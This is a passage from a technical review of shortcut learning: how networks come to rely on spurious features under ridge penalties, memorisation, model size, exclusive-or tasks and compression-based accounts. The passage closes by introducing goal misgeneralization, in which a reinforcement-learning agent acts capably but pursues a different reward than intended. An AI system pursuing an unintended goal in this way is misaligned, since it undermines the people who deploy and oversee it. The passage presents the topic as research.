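They also trained nonlinear networks on data from the model itself. The double crossing appeared with two to five layers and hidden layers of 2 to 1,024 units. In their standard network it appeared in the error rates as well as the losses, so loss and accuracy don't always differ as they did in the shared-centre case. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, gave a similar result. Weight decay, which works like a ridge penalty, changed the final order in favour of the high-variance group. The theory explains this too, because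 a high-variance group needs smaller weights.

### Reading bias from early training

Several correction methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, and use its early mistakes to find minority examples without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model for a limited number of epochs, collects the training examples that model misclassifies, and gives them more weight when training a second model. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 73% to 87%. The group with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the collected mistakes, and 88% of its examples were among those mistakes.

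Liu and colleagues left open why briefly trained models rely so consistently on spurious features. The two timescales explain this for a linear student. In the example with v = 16, the student misclassifies almost exactly the minority from very early in training until well past 20d examples, so their method would have a long period in which to identify the minority.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a related result for a linearised network. It applies when the strength of the spurious feature, multiplied by 1 − 2p, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where p is the fraction of minority examples. If p is 5%, the spurious feature has to be just over 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. Under this condition, there is an early period of training in which the expected loss is above log 2 (the loss of a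 model that gives both labels equal probability) on every minority example and below log 2 on every majority example.

A high early loss may also have other causes. In the shared-centre example, a method that stopped after 30d examples and gave more weight to high losses would favour group +, the majority, which ends with the lower loss anyway. In the example with two crossings, the same method would select group − if it stopped after d examples, group + after 150d and group − again at the end. Jain and colleagues warn that such transient effects could confound existing correction methods.

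The Waterbirds results also show that early mistakes have more than one cause. Liu and colleagues found that these mistakes included many images of waterbirds on water, even though the background gives the right answer for them. They attribute these mistakes to the rarity of the waterbird label. Giving these images extra weight helped, since removing them from the collected mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy by six points.

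On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* worked well only when its first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs. Choosing its settings by average rather than worst-group accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy from 87% to 63%. The method therefore still needs some examples with group labels, although 119 were enough on Waterbirds. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* proposes SPARE, which clusters the network's outputs within each class after only one or two epochs on the standard benchmarks. In the paper's tests, *Just Train Twice* mistook many minority examples for majority ones, and its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 83%, compared with 92% for SPARE.

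Neither method works if the network learns the two features at about the same time. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets in which the spurious feature was only somewhat simpler than the core feature. The overlap between each method's inferred minority and the true minority (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) stayed below 0.5, and giving the inferred examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. They argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work, because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. The corresponding case in the linear model is a small v/Δ, for which the two timescales are nearly equal.

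### Why the feature fades in this model

Three favourable conditions cause the spurious feature to lose most of its influence on the direction of the student's weights. First, training is online, so every example is new. A network that reuses a limited training set can memorise the minority examples, which then stop pushing it towards the core feature. Online training keeps supplying new minority examples that the student still gets wrong.

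Second, there is no penalty on the weights. In the example with v = 16, adding a ridge penalty of λ = 1 to a loss of half the squared error would preserve 94% of the student's final weight along the shift vector, but only 9% of its weight in the perpendicular directions. A penalty shrinks the weights most in the directions that the student learns slowly, so it can make the early preference permanent.

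The third condition is that the student can nearly match the teacher. Both are linear, and the teacher's output determines the label, so the cloud provides no further information once the student has learned that output. In the introduction's two-feature example, by contrast, noise in the core feature left the spurious one useful. A rule that is harder to learn can also prolong the early phase. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a nonlinear network, which still relies on the spurious feature after seeing enough examples to learn the core rule on its own.

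## How much of a spurious feature do regularisation and model size let in?

A ridge penalty can make a student rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature determines the label exactly. The following illustration differs from the introduction's two-feature problem only in the core feature, which now has no noise but is small. It equals ay, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and a² = 0.1. The spurious feature still equals y, except in the 5% of examples that form the minority group, where it equals −y.

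A linear student has unlimited data and minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. Let an example's score be the student's output multiplied by the true label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The core feature adds some amount u to every score. The spurious feature adds b to majority scores and subtracts b from minority scores. The best values solve

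(a² + λ)u + 0.9a²b = a²

0.9u + (1 + λ)b = 0.9.

| Ridge penalty λ | Core part, u | Spurious part, b | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.86 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.37 |

With no penalty, the student puts all its weight on the core feature and classifies every example correctly. At λ = 0.1, it misclassifies every minority example but still classifies every majority example correctly. Any penalty above about 0.024 reverses the minority's scores.

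This happens because the core feature is small. To produce an output of 1 from the core feature alone, the model needs a weight of 3.2, which adds 10 to the sum of squared weights. The spurious feature needs a weight of only 1 and is wrong for just 5% of examples. Multiplying the core feature by √10 would add no information, but at λ = 0.1 it would raise the minority score from −0.44 to +0.5.

Core features without noise also occur in standard benchmarks. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA, but that models trained in the usual way still rely on shortcuts.

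### A measure of reliance

Bombari and Mondelli test a model on composite images that keep the background of one photograph, such as the blue behind a boat, but replace its main object with one from another random image. They measure spurious reliance by the covariance C between the model's output on these composites and the label of the original photograph. The new object is unrelated to that label, so only the background can make C positive. A high C also implies errors on the composites. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on the composites is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 when C = 0.6.

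In their linear model, the label is w\*·x plus noise, and w\* is zero on all the spurious inputs. With no penalty and more examples than inputs, the student's weights equal w\* plus an error due entirely to the label noise. This error averages to zero, so C does too. With many more examples than inputs, C is close to zero for nearly every training set.

A penalty changes the average weights themselves. In high dimension, C is close to

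w̄ · PΣw\*, with w̄ = (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σw\*,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs and P sets the core coordinates to zero. The vector Σw\* contains each input's covariance with the label, and w̄ contains the student's typical weights. C therefore multiplies each spurious input's weight by its covariance with the label and adds up the results.

The effective penalty τ solves 1 − λ/τ = tr[Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹]/n. Up to a factor of n, it is the κ of kernel regression. It equals λ when data are unlimited and exceeds λ otherwise. With fewer examples than input dimensions, τ stays positive even as λ goes to zero, so removing the explicit penalty no longer stops the model from relying on the spurious feature.

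In the illustration, C is 0.9b, which is 0.58 at λ = 0.1 and only 0.07 at λ = 10. The student still misclassifies the entire minority at λ = 10. A large penalty shrinks both C and every output, but classification depends only on the signs of the outputs. A low C is therefore reassuring only if the outputs are of normal size.

### Why some spurious features are easy

With unlimited data, ridge regression keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the weight along a principal direction with variance v. In the illustration, the widest direction has variance 1.08 and lies mostly along the spurious feature. The narrowest has variance 0.018 and lies mostly along the core feature. With λ = 0.1, the student keeps 92% of its weight along the widest direction but only 15% along the narrowest, which it needs to classify the minority correctly.

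Bombari and Mondelli derive an upper bound on C that depends on two properties of the spurious feature. The bound rises with the feature's largest variance in any direction. They call a feature simple if a few directions dominate its variance, as with a background that looks much the same across many images. The bound is lower when more of the spurious feature's variance remains once the core feature is known. In the illustration, 0.19 of a total variance of 1 remains.

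They tested the effect of simplicity on CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. Adding random noise to the border made its dominant directions less prominent, and C fell. But the noise also weakened the border's correlation with the object, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity.

A penalty can also keep spurious features out. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) study linear probes, which are regressions that estimate some quantity from a network's internal activations. They call a direction spurious if it correlates with the quantity in the sample but changing the activations along it does not change the network's output as it should. An unpenalised probe, like the least-squares student under covariate shift, can acquire large accidental weights along directions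 that hardly vary, and a penalty prevents this.

In the language model Llama-2-7B, an unpenalised probe for people's birth years fitted the data better than a ridge probe, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25. But replacing one person's activation along the unpenalised probe's direction with another's had almost no effect on the year the model gave. The same swap along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the mean squared error between the model's answer and the other person's decade of birth. The two results agree because a penalty suppresses low-variance directions, whether they are core or spurious, and so does harm when the core feature varies less than the spurious one.

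### Better on ordinary data, worse after the shift

Bombari and Mondelli assume that there are enough examples per input and that the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data then lies in a range where C is positive and rises with the penalty.

This is because a small penalty reduces the error from label noise in proportion to λ, whereas the systematic error it introduces grows only as λ². Some penalty therefore always lowers the total error, but C also grows in proportion to λ.

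The next table shows the trade-off for their standard simulated data, which have 400 core inputs, 400 spurious inputs, 2,000 examples and label noise of variance 0.25. The ordinary error and C come from their formulas. The last column comes from applying the covariate-shift formula of Canatar and colleagues to test data in which the core and spurious features are independent. Both errors exclude label noise.

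| Ridge penalty λ | Ordinary test error | C | Error with independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

Tuning on ordinary data would select a penalty of about 0.1. This lowers the ordinary error by a quarter but gives no improvement once the correlation breaks. A penalty about a third as large would be best for the shifted data. Removing the penalty eliminates the average reliance on the spurious feature but leaves the weights so noisy that the shifted error is no lower than at 0.1. Minimising C therefore does not minimise the error after the shift.

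When Bombari and Mondelli held the penalty fixed and made the spurious feature easier to learn, C rose and the ordinary test error fell, both in simulations and on the CIFAR-10 images. In this case, someone who checked only the ordinary test error would miss the rise in C.

### A penalty built into wide models

An over-parameterised network still relies on the spurious feature when the regularisation penalty is removed. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer ReLU networks on the boats and trucks, and on handwritten zeros and ones whose colour usually matched the digit. C stayed well above zero as λ approached zero, unlike in the linear model.

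They explain this with random-feature regression. When the number of random features N is much larger than n, they prove that the model gives almost the same output on a new input as a linear student with ridge penalty

λ̃ = (D/μ₁²) · (μ̃²/n + λ/N).

Here D is the number of inputs, μ₁ is the strength of the activation function's linear part, and μ̃² is the squared strength of its nonlinear part. Earlier results showed that the two models have equal average errors. This result also covers individual predictions on inputs from a different distribution, which is needed to calculate C.

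The term with μ̃² remains when λ = 0. In high dimension, the nonlinear parts of the features are nearly uncorrelated between different inputs, so they help the model fit its training examples but barely affect its predictions for new inputs. This leaves less of the label for the linear part to fit, as a penalty would.

For the simulated data above, Bombari and Mondelli estimate this built-in penalty to be about 0.05 for the tanh activation and 0.005 for one that is almost linear. The formula for C gives about 0.16 and 0.02, respectively. In their simulations, the unpenalised tanh model clearly relied on the spurious feature, while the almost linear one hardly did.

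Once the model is very wide, its exact width N matters little. With λ = 0, N does not appear in the formula, and with λ above zero, increasing N reduces the effective penalty. More data also reduces it. The theorem therefore explains why a wide nonlinear model relies on a spurious feature that a linear model with the same data would ignore, but it doesn't predict that this reliance keeps growing with model size.

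### Memorising the minority

Experiments had linked model size to spurious correlations several years earlier. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on CelebA, where gender predicts blond hair, and on Waterbirds, reweighting the loss so that every group counted equally. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group.

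On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, compared with over 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no over-parameterised model got below 42.4%. The large models fitted the minority's training examples perfectly, so they must have fitted them in a way that did not carry over to new examples, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorisation.

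Their explanation compares how many examples a student must memorise with each feature. In the introduction's noisy example, the core feature alone misclassifies 16% of examples. Out of 1,000 training examples, a student that uses it must memorise about 160, while one that uses the spurious feature must memorise only the 50 in the minority. Memorising takes extra weight, and training favours solutions with small weights, so the student comes to rely on the spurious feature.

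They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with many pure-noise inputs. If the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without the noise inputs, a reweighted classifier can keep that error below a quarter. In simulations with a 90% majority, large models did worse on the minority, but this effect disappeared when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature carried no signal.

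A student can also memorise training examples instead of relying on a noise-free core feature, if that feature needs a large weight. Sagawa and colleagues left this case for future work. If the small-core student has a very large number of pure-noise inputs, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so the student can correct its output on one training example with almost no effect on the others. If each noise vector has squared length s², correcting an error e adds e²/s² to the sum of squared weights.

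When training finds the smallest weights that fit every label exactly, the student's weights on its two real features minimise their squared size plus the sum of e²/s² over the training examples. This is ridge regression with λ = s²/n, so the ability to memorise acts as a penalty, as the nonlinear parts of random features do. With s² = 100 and 1,000 examples, λ is 0.1. The student fits all 50 minority training examples, but its average score on new minority examples is −0.44, as in the first table. With 10,000 examples and the same s², λ is 0.01 and the score is +0.37.

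As with class imbalance, reweighting does not help a student that fits every training example. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size helps, because the spurious feature then no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network this way on 3.4% of the CelebA data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, and its average error was about the same as that of the best small network.

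They also found that a strong ridge penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. Reweighting by group removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, and the penalty stops the model from fitting every example, so the weights have an effect again. The first table appears to show the opposite because its student uses unweighted data, in which the spurious feature predicts the label. Without reweighting, strong penalties did not help in their experiments.

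### Later evidence on model size

The harm that Sagawa and colleagues found is specific to reweighted training. With ordinary training, their models did badly on the worst group at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training across several architectures and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language benchmark, but models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

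Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing the data by subsampling or reweighting worked as well as more elaborate remedies. They add that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

The effect of model size also depends on how the classes are balanced. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points when the models fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points when they did not. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

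No single balancing method worked well on every dataset. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, giving the rarer class more weight helped early in training, but worst-group accuracy eventually became no better than without balancing. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided this problem but did harm on Waterbirds, where the larger class contains a small minority group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also reports large differences in worst-group accuracy between balancing methods with nearly identical average accuracies.

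Solvable models give mixed results too. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but which follow different linear rules. For random-feature regression, adding features beyond n lowers the minority's error or leaves it unchanged. For plain linear regression with little noise, over-parameterisation raises it. In random-feature classification, larger models harm the minority when the angle between the two rules exceeds 90°. The model has no spurious feature, so these results show how size affects minorities in general, not whether larger models rely more on shortcuts.

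Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) address the original question more directly in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. In one setting they analyse, both groups share some core features, but only the minority's inputs vary along extraneous ones. As the model grows, the minority's error can level off above the majority's, so increasing size alone may not close the gap. The minority's error can also peak at intermediate sizes, so an experiment covering a narrow range of sizes could find that it rises with size or that it falls.

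### Help under covariate shift, harm here

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that adding features to an over-parameterised model never raises its error under the covariate shifts they study. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, breaking the correlation between core and spurious features is also a covariate shift, because the labelling rule stays the same, but the two sets of results are compatible.

The random-feature formula for the shifted error is A + B · n/(N − n). Increasing the number of features, N, shrinks only the second term, which comes from variation between trained models. The average model's reliance on a spurious feature contributes to A, which does not depend on N. A larger model can therefore have a lower error after a shift while relying on the spurious feature just as much.

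Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume a teacher that is equally likely to point in any direction. Their result concerns the average over these teachers, many of which have large weights along the high-variance directions that a penalty preserves. The small-core example has a single teacher that depends on a feature with little variance. An average over teachers can hide this case, just as an average over examples can hide a minority.

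The theorem also differs from the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues in that it does not involve reweighting and compares only models that already have more features than examples. In those experiments, the best models were too small to fit all the data, and they did well because reweighting still affected them. Larger models lost that benefit. Small models trained without reweighting also did badly, so much of the harm from size came from reweighting no longer working.

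## Does a nonlinear network recover from a shortcut?

The linear online student relies on the spurious feature early on but then turns towards the teacher, because the core feature has a gradient from the first example, even if a smaller one. A nonlinear rule may have almost no gradient at the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar study exclusive-or, the simplest rule of this kind, and prove that a network can still rely entirely on the shortcut at about the point where it would otherwise have learned the rule. Their theorem concerns growing dimension and leaves constants unspecified, so unlike the exact solutions in earlier sections, it does not give the accuracy for a particular d and p. Most of the other results below are also theorems, bounds or simulations, not closed-form solutions.

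### Exclusive-or with a linear shortcut

Each input has d coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they agree. The third coordinate, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals y except in the minority group, which makes up a fraction p of the examples (the paper writes λ for p). The other d − 3 coordinates are noise.

The student is a two-layer ReLU network. Its output is an average over neurons, each contributing a·max(0, w·x), where w is the neuron's weight vector and a its output weight. Both start at a small scale θ. Online gradient descent trains both layers on the cross-entropy loss, with a new batch of examples at every step. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that when the data contain no shortcut, such a network learns exclusive-or from a number of examples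 equal to d times a power of log d.

### Why the shortcut has a head start

While the outputs are close to zero, every example counts equally in the gradient. Training then changes a neuron's weight on x₃ in proportion to a times the average of y·x₃, with inputs on which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. The average of y·x₃ over all inputs is 1 − 2p and the neuron is active on about half of them, so the change is roughly proportional to a(½ − p).

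Neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label on its own, so exclusive-or has no comparable gradient. A neuron with positive a has to align with (1, −1) in the first two coordinates, or with its opposite. Inputs that begin (1, −1) push the weights one way, and inputs that begin (−1, 1), which have the same label, push them back. The two effects cancel unless the neuron is active on one kind of input and inactive on the other. This requires the other coordinates to contribute so little to w·x that the first two decide its sign, which happens with probability about 1/√d when the starting weights are random.

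At p = 0.1, the gradient along the shortcut is about √d times the gradient along a typical neuron's core direction, which is a factor of 10 for d = 100 and 100 for d = 10,000. The core weight starts far behind the shortcut weight, but it can still grow exponentially, because a larger core weight makes the cancellation less complete.

### From head start to suppression

Training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on x₃ comes to have the same sign as a. A neuron supports the shortcut when these signs match, which is true of only about half the neurons at the start. The gradient a(½ − p) has the sign of a, so it flips the sign of the weight on x₃ in the others. This takes about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

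The spurious weight then grows exponentially, because a larger weight on x₃ increases a, which increases the gradient on x₃. After about (log log d)/η further steps, the network's prediction equals x₃ on nearly all inputs. The core weight is still close to its starting size, although nothing has suppressed it yet. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of these two phases holds for any fixed p below ½.

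Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of training. An example's margin γ is the network's output times the true label, and cross-entropy gives the example a gradient weight of 1/(1 + e^γ). Majority examples now have margins close to a positive value γ̄, and minority examples have margins close to −γ̄. As γ̄ grows, the majority's gradient weights shrink roughly as e^(−γ̄). Minority examples keep nearly full weight but are very few, so little gradient remains for learning any other feature.

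The spurious weight s changes at each step by approximately

ηs · [1/(1 + e^γ̄) − p].

Its growth slows but continues as long as p is smaller than about e^(−γ̄). By the end of the run, γ̄ has reached about log log d, so e^(−γ̄) is about 1/log d. The proof therefore requires p to shrink faster than 1/log d.

### The theorem and its condition

Under that condition, and with suitable network and training settings, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0 as d grows. If the starting weights shrink only as a power of log d, a batch size of d times a power of log d is enough, and the run is shorter than Glasgow's by a factor of log log d. If the starting weights shrink as a power of d, the number of steps matches Glasgow's, but the batches must be much larger. The network then trains on far more data than it would need to learn exclusive-or alone, yet still does not learn it,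 although LaBonte and Muthukumar note that smaller starting weights also slow learning of exclusive-or.

This failure requires the minority's share of the data, p, to tend to zero, but the number of minority examples can still be large. If p = 1/(log d)², for instance, each batch contains far more than d of them. That is enough to identify the rule, but the network fails because these examples make up too small a part of the gradient.

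The theorem also describes accuracy at one stopping time and leaves open what a longer run would do.

### A fixed minority fraction

If p stays fixed as d grows, the formula for the spurious weight has a resting point at

γ̄ = log((1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.1, the network then predicts the shortcut's label with 90% confidence, which is how often the shortcut is right. Qiu and colleagues, whose experiments preceded the theorem, derived the same value for the best prediction based on the spurious feature alone.

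At the resting point, each majority example has gradient weight p and each minority example has 1 − p. The average over all examples is 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ in an untrained network. The shortcut therefore multiplies the core feature's gradient by 4p(1 − p), a factor that Qiu and colleagues also derive. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the minority group, however small it is.

LaBonte and Muthukumar use an idealised model of a single neuron to estimate when the core weight overtakes the spurious one. Let γ\* be the resting value above and c the core weight once the spurious weight has settled. The crossing time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, is

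log(√γ\* / c) / [2p(1 − p)γ\*].

The next table uses the learning rate of 0.05 from their simulations and c = 0.001, a typical starting value for d = 100 and θ = 0.01.

| Minority fraction p | Core gradient, relative to no shortcut | Crossing time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 571 | 11,400 |

If the formula also held when p shrinks with d, the network in the theorem would eventually recover, but this would take roughly 1/(p log(1/p)) times as long as the run in the theorem. But the formula is unreliable near p = ½ because it assumes that a neuron's output weight equals its spurious weight, so it predicts slow learning of the core rule even when there is hardly any shortcut.

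The simulations support recovery at a fixed p. With 100 dimensions, ten neurons and a large enough p, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn exclusive-or around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons used the core feature and the others used the shortcut, with more using the core feature when p was larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. A proof would need a different method, because the margins no longer stay close to γ̄ and −γ̄.

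Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with harder rules. In their main experiments, the core feature was a parity, the product of several coordinates, and the spurious feature was a parity of fewer coordinates. Given unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core rule perfectly, even at p = 0.01. The learning time hardly depended on p above a threshold, but rose sharply when p fell below it.

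They also tested "staircase" rules, in which a single coordinate predicts part of the label and others refine the prediction. The network learned the core and spurious staircases at the same time. The clear separation between an early shortcut and a late core rule therefore depends on a core rule like exclusive-or, in which no single coordinate predicts part of the label.

### Why the shortcut stays

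A network that has learned the core rule can keep the shortcut because the loss continues to favour it. As in the previous section, let u be the core feature's contribution to the margin and b the spurious feature's contribution, so that majority examples have margin u + b and minority examples u − b. Qiu and colleagues write the average loss as

(1 − p)·log(1 + e^(−u−b)) + p·log(1 + e^(−u+b)).

The b that minimises this loss is log((1 − p)/p) when u = 0 and falls towards half that value as u grows. At p = 0.1 it falls from 2.2 to 1.1. Qiu and colleagues write that b vanishes as u grows, but minimising their formula gives half the starting value. The network classifies minority examples correctly once u exceeds b, at u ≈ 1.4. It can therefore classify every example correctly while about half of the shortcut's influence remains. If a later shift made the core feature harder to detect, for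 instance by blurring the birds but not their backgrounds, u would shrink and the shortcut could determine the prediction again.

In the parity experiments with p = 0.1, the spurious neurons kept their weights through long training, even with regularisation. At p = 0.4, the network partly forgot the spurious feature as it learned the core one. Retraining only the last layer on data with groups of equal size sets p to ½, where the best b is zero. Qiu and colleagues found that this works mainly by reducing the output weights of the spurious neurons. Retraining can help only if the network has already learned the core feature, and the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem has not.

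### A core feature with a gradient from the start

The condition that Fazla and Hashemi give for early reliance on a spurious feature comes from comparing two growth rates in a spiked model. The model assumes that the network consists of two subnetworks with separate weights, one for each feature, and that the features themselves do not change during training. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features. Initially, every example has the same gradient weight. The core subnetwork's output agrees with every label, so it grows at rate β_c/2. The spurious subnetwork gains from majority examples and loses from minority ones, so it grows at rate β_s(1 − 2p)/2. The spurious subnetwork is therefore faster if and only if

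β_s(1 − 2p) > β_c.

This covers only the start of training. Following the same equations further gives a more favourable outcome than the exclusive-or theorem. Every example in both groups increases the core part u, while the spurious part b stops growing once the minority's larger gradient weights offset the majority's greater number of examples. The minority's margins eventually become positive for any p above zero. This happens because the core subnetwork has a fixed strength from the start, whereas the exclusive-or network has to build its core feature from almost nothing.

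Fazla and Hashemi also let feature strengths vary between examples. A minority example's loss then rises at first only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature. The network could get a minority example right early on if, for instance, it shows a bird against an indistinct background, so a method that looks for minority examples among early mistakes would miss it.

### Batch size and optimiser

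LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires batches large enough to make each step nearly free of sampling noise, but that noise may affect whether a network relies on the shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model the training examples as players in a game, each of which can strengthen either a core or a shortcut subnetwork. In their model, gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork, while small random batches mainly train the core one. On coloured handwritten digits, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it.

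This does not contradict the exclusive-or theorem, which does not cover small batches. Li and colleagues also assume that both subnetworks have already formed. Forming the core subnetwork is the difficult step in the exclusive-or problem, so their result may apply only to the later part of training.

An optimiser that learns features at more similar rates helps only if the network would otherwise learn the unreliable feature first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser of this kind, on digits with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.

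### More data can help and later harm

The results so far follow the weights during training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask which predictor gives the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a predictor for N labels is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and D is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with its help. With few labels, a simple predictor wins even if it is inaccurate. With more labels, accuracy justifies a longer description.

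The following illustration has three predictors, each with confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Predictor | Description, L | Accuracy | Bits per label, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 bits | 90% | 0.47 |
| Core feature | 1,000 bits | 95% | 0.29 |
| Core feature and a complex cue | 10,000 bits | 99% | 0.08 |

The shortcut gives the shortest total description up to about 4,900 labels, the core feature does from there to about 44,000, and the predictor with the complex cue does beyond that. If the complex cue holds only in the training environments, such as the particular hospitals that supplied a set of scans, more data first makes the model more robust and later makes it less robust. The robust range can also be empty. If the predictor with the complex cue took only 1,500 bits to describe, it would replace the shortcut at about 3,600 labels, and the core feature alone would never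 give the shortest total description.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Colour was the simple shortcut, and the complex cue was a watermark from a set of patterns specific to each environment. They measured L by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra loss before each network had learned its feature, so "simple" here means quick to learn. Across their settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched away from colour earlier when the colours were noisier, and switched to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns.

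Measurements on separate features correctly predicted behaviour when the features competed, which is a substantial test of the theory. The prediction is not fully independent of what it predicts, because the complexity measure comes from networks of the same kind. The theory predicts sudden switches because it considers only predictors that use separate sets of features, but the switches were gradual in practice.

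The value of p matters in this account, as it does in the crossing-time formula. If the core feature in the illustration were perfectly accurate, switching away from the shortcut would take about 1,900 labels at p = 0.1 and about 11,000 at p = 0.01, and it would never happen at p = 0. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at p = 0, in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Both predicted the label perfectly, and the trained networks ignored the photograph.

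### When the shortcut fades, persists or wins

| Setting | Kind of result | What happens to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Linear student, squared loss | Exact solution | Loses most of its influence on the weights' direction |
| Exclusive-or, p shrinking faster than 1/log d | Theorem | Wins throughout the run |
| Exclusive-or, fixed p | Simulations and an idealised formula | The core rule overtakes it, but it persists |
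| Spiked model | Theorem about early training | Leads at first if β_s(1 − 2p) > β_c |
| Compression account | Idealised criterion, tested on digits | Wins with little data and loses with more |

In the linear model of Jain and colleagues, learning the shortcut does not slow down learning of the core feature, because the gradient of the squared loss is linear in the weights. Cross-entropy loss couples the two features. Once the shortcut classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute little to the gradient, so learning the core feature depends heavily on the minority examples. Recovery time then depends strongly on p, unlike the timescales in the linear model.

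Whether recovery corrects errors on the minority also depends on the loss. Squared loss penalises large outputs, which is why the linear student still misclassified most of the minority. With cross-entropy, the core part can keep growing until it exceeds the spurious part, so the exclusive-or network can retain a substantial shortcut and still classify the minority correctly.

In all these cases, recovery also requires the core feature to be at least as informative as the shortcut, and full recovery requires it to determine the label. When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut stays useful for predicting the label, as in the introduction's example. This noise also causes the switch to complex cues in the compression account.

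Recovery in these simulations also depends on online training, because a network that reuses its data can memorise the minority examples that supply half of the core feature's gradient.

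## What is goal misgeneralization, and what theory does it have?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions from what it observes) by trying to earn a numerical reward. They say an agent misgeneralizes its goal if the environment changes in some way and the agent then earns little reward because it acts capably but as if to maximise a different reward. They class this as a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, like the failures in earlier sections.

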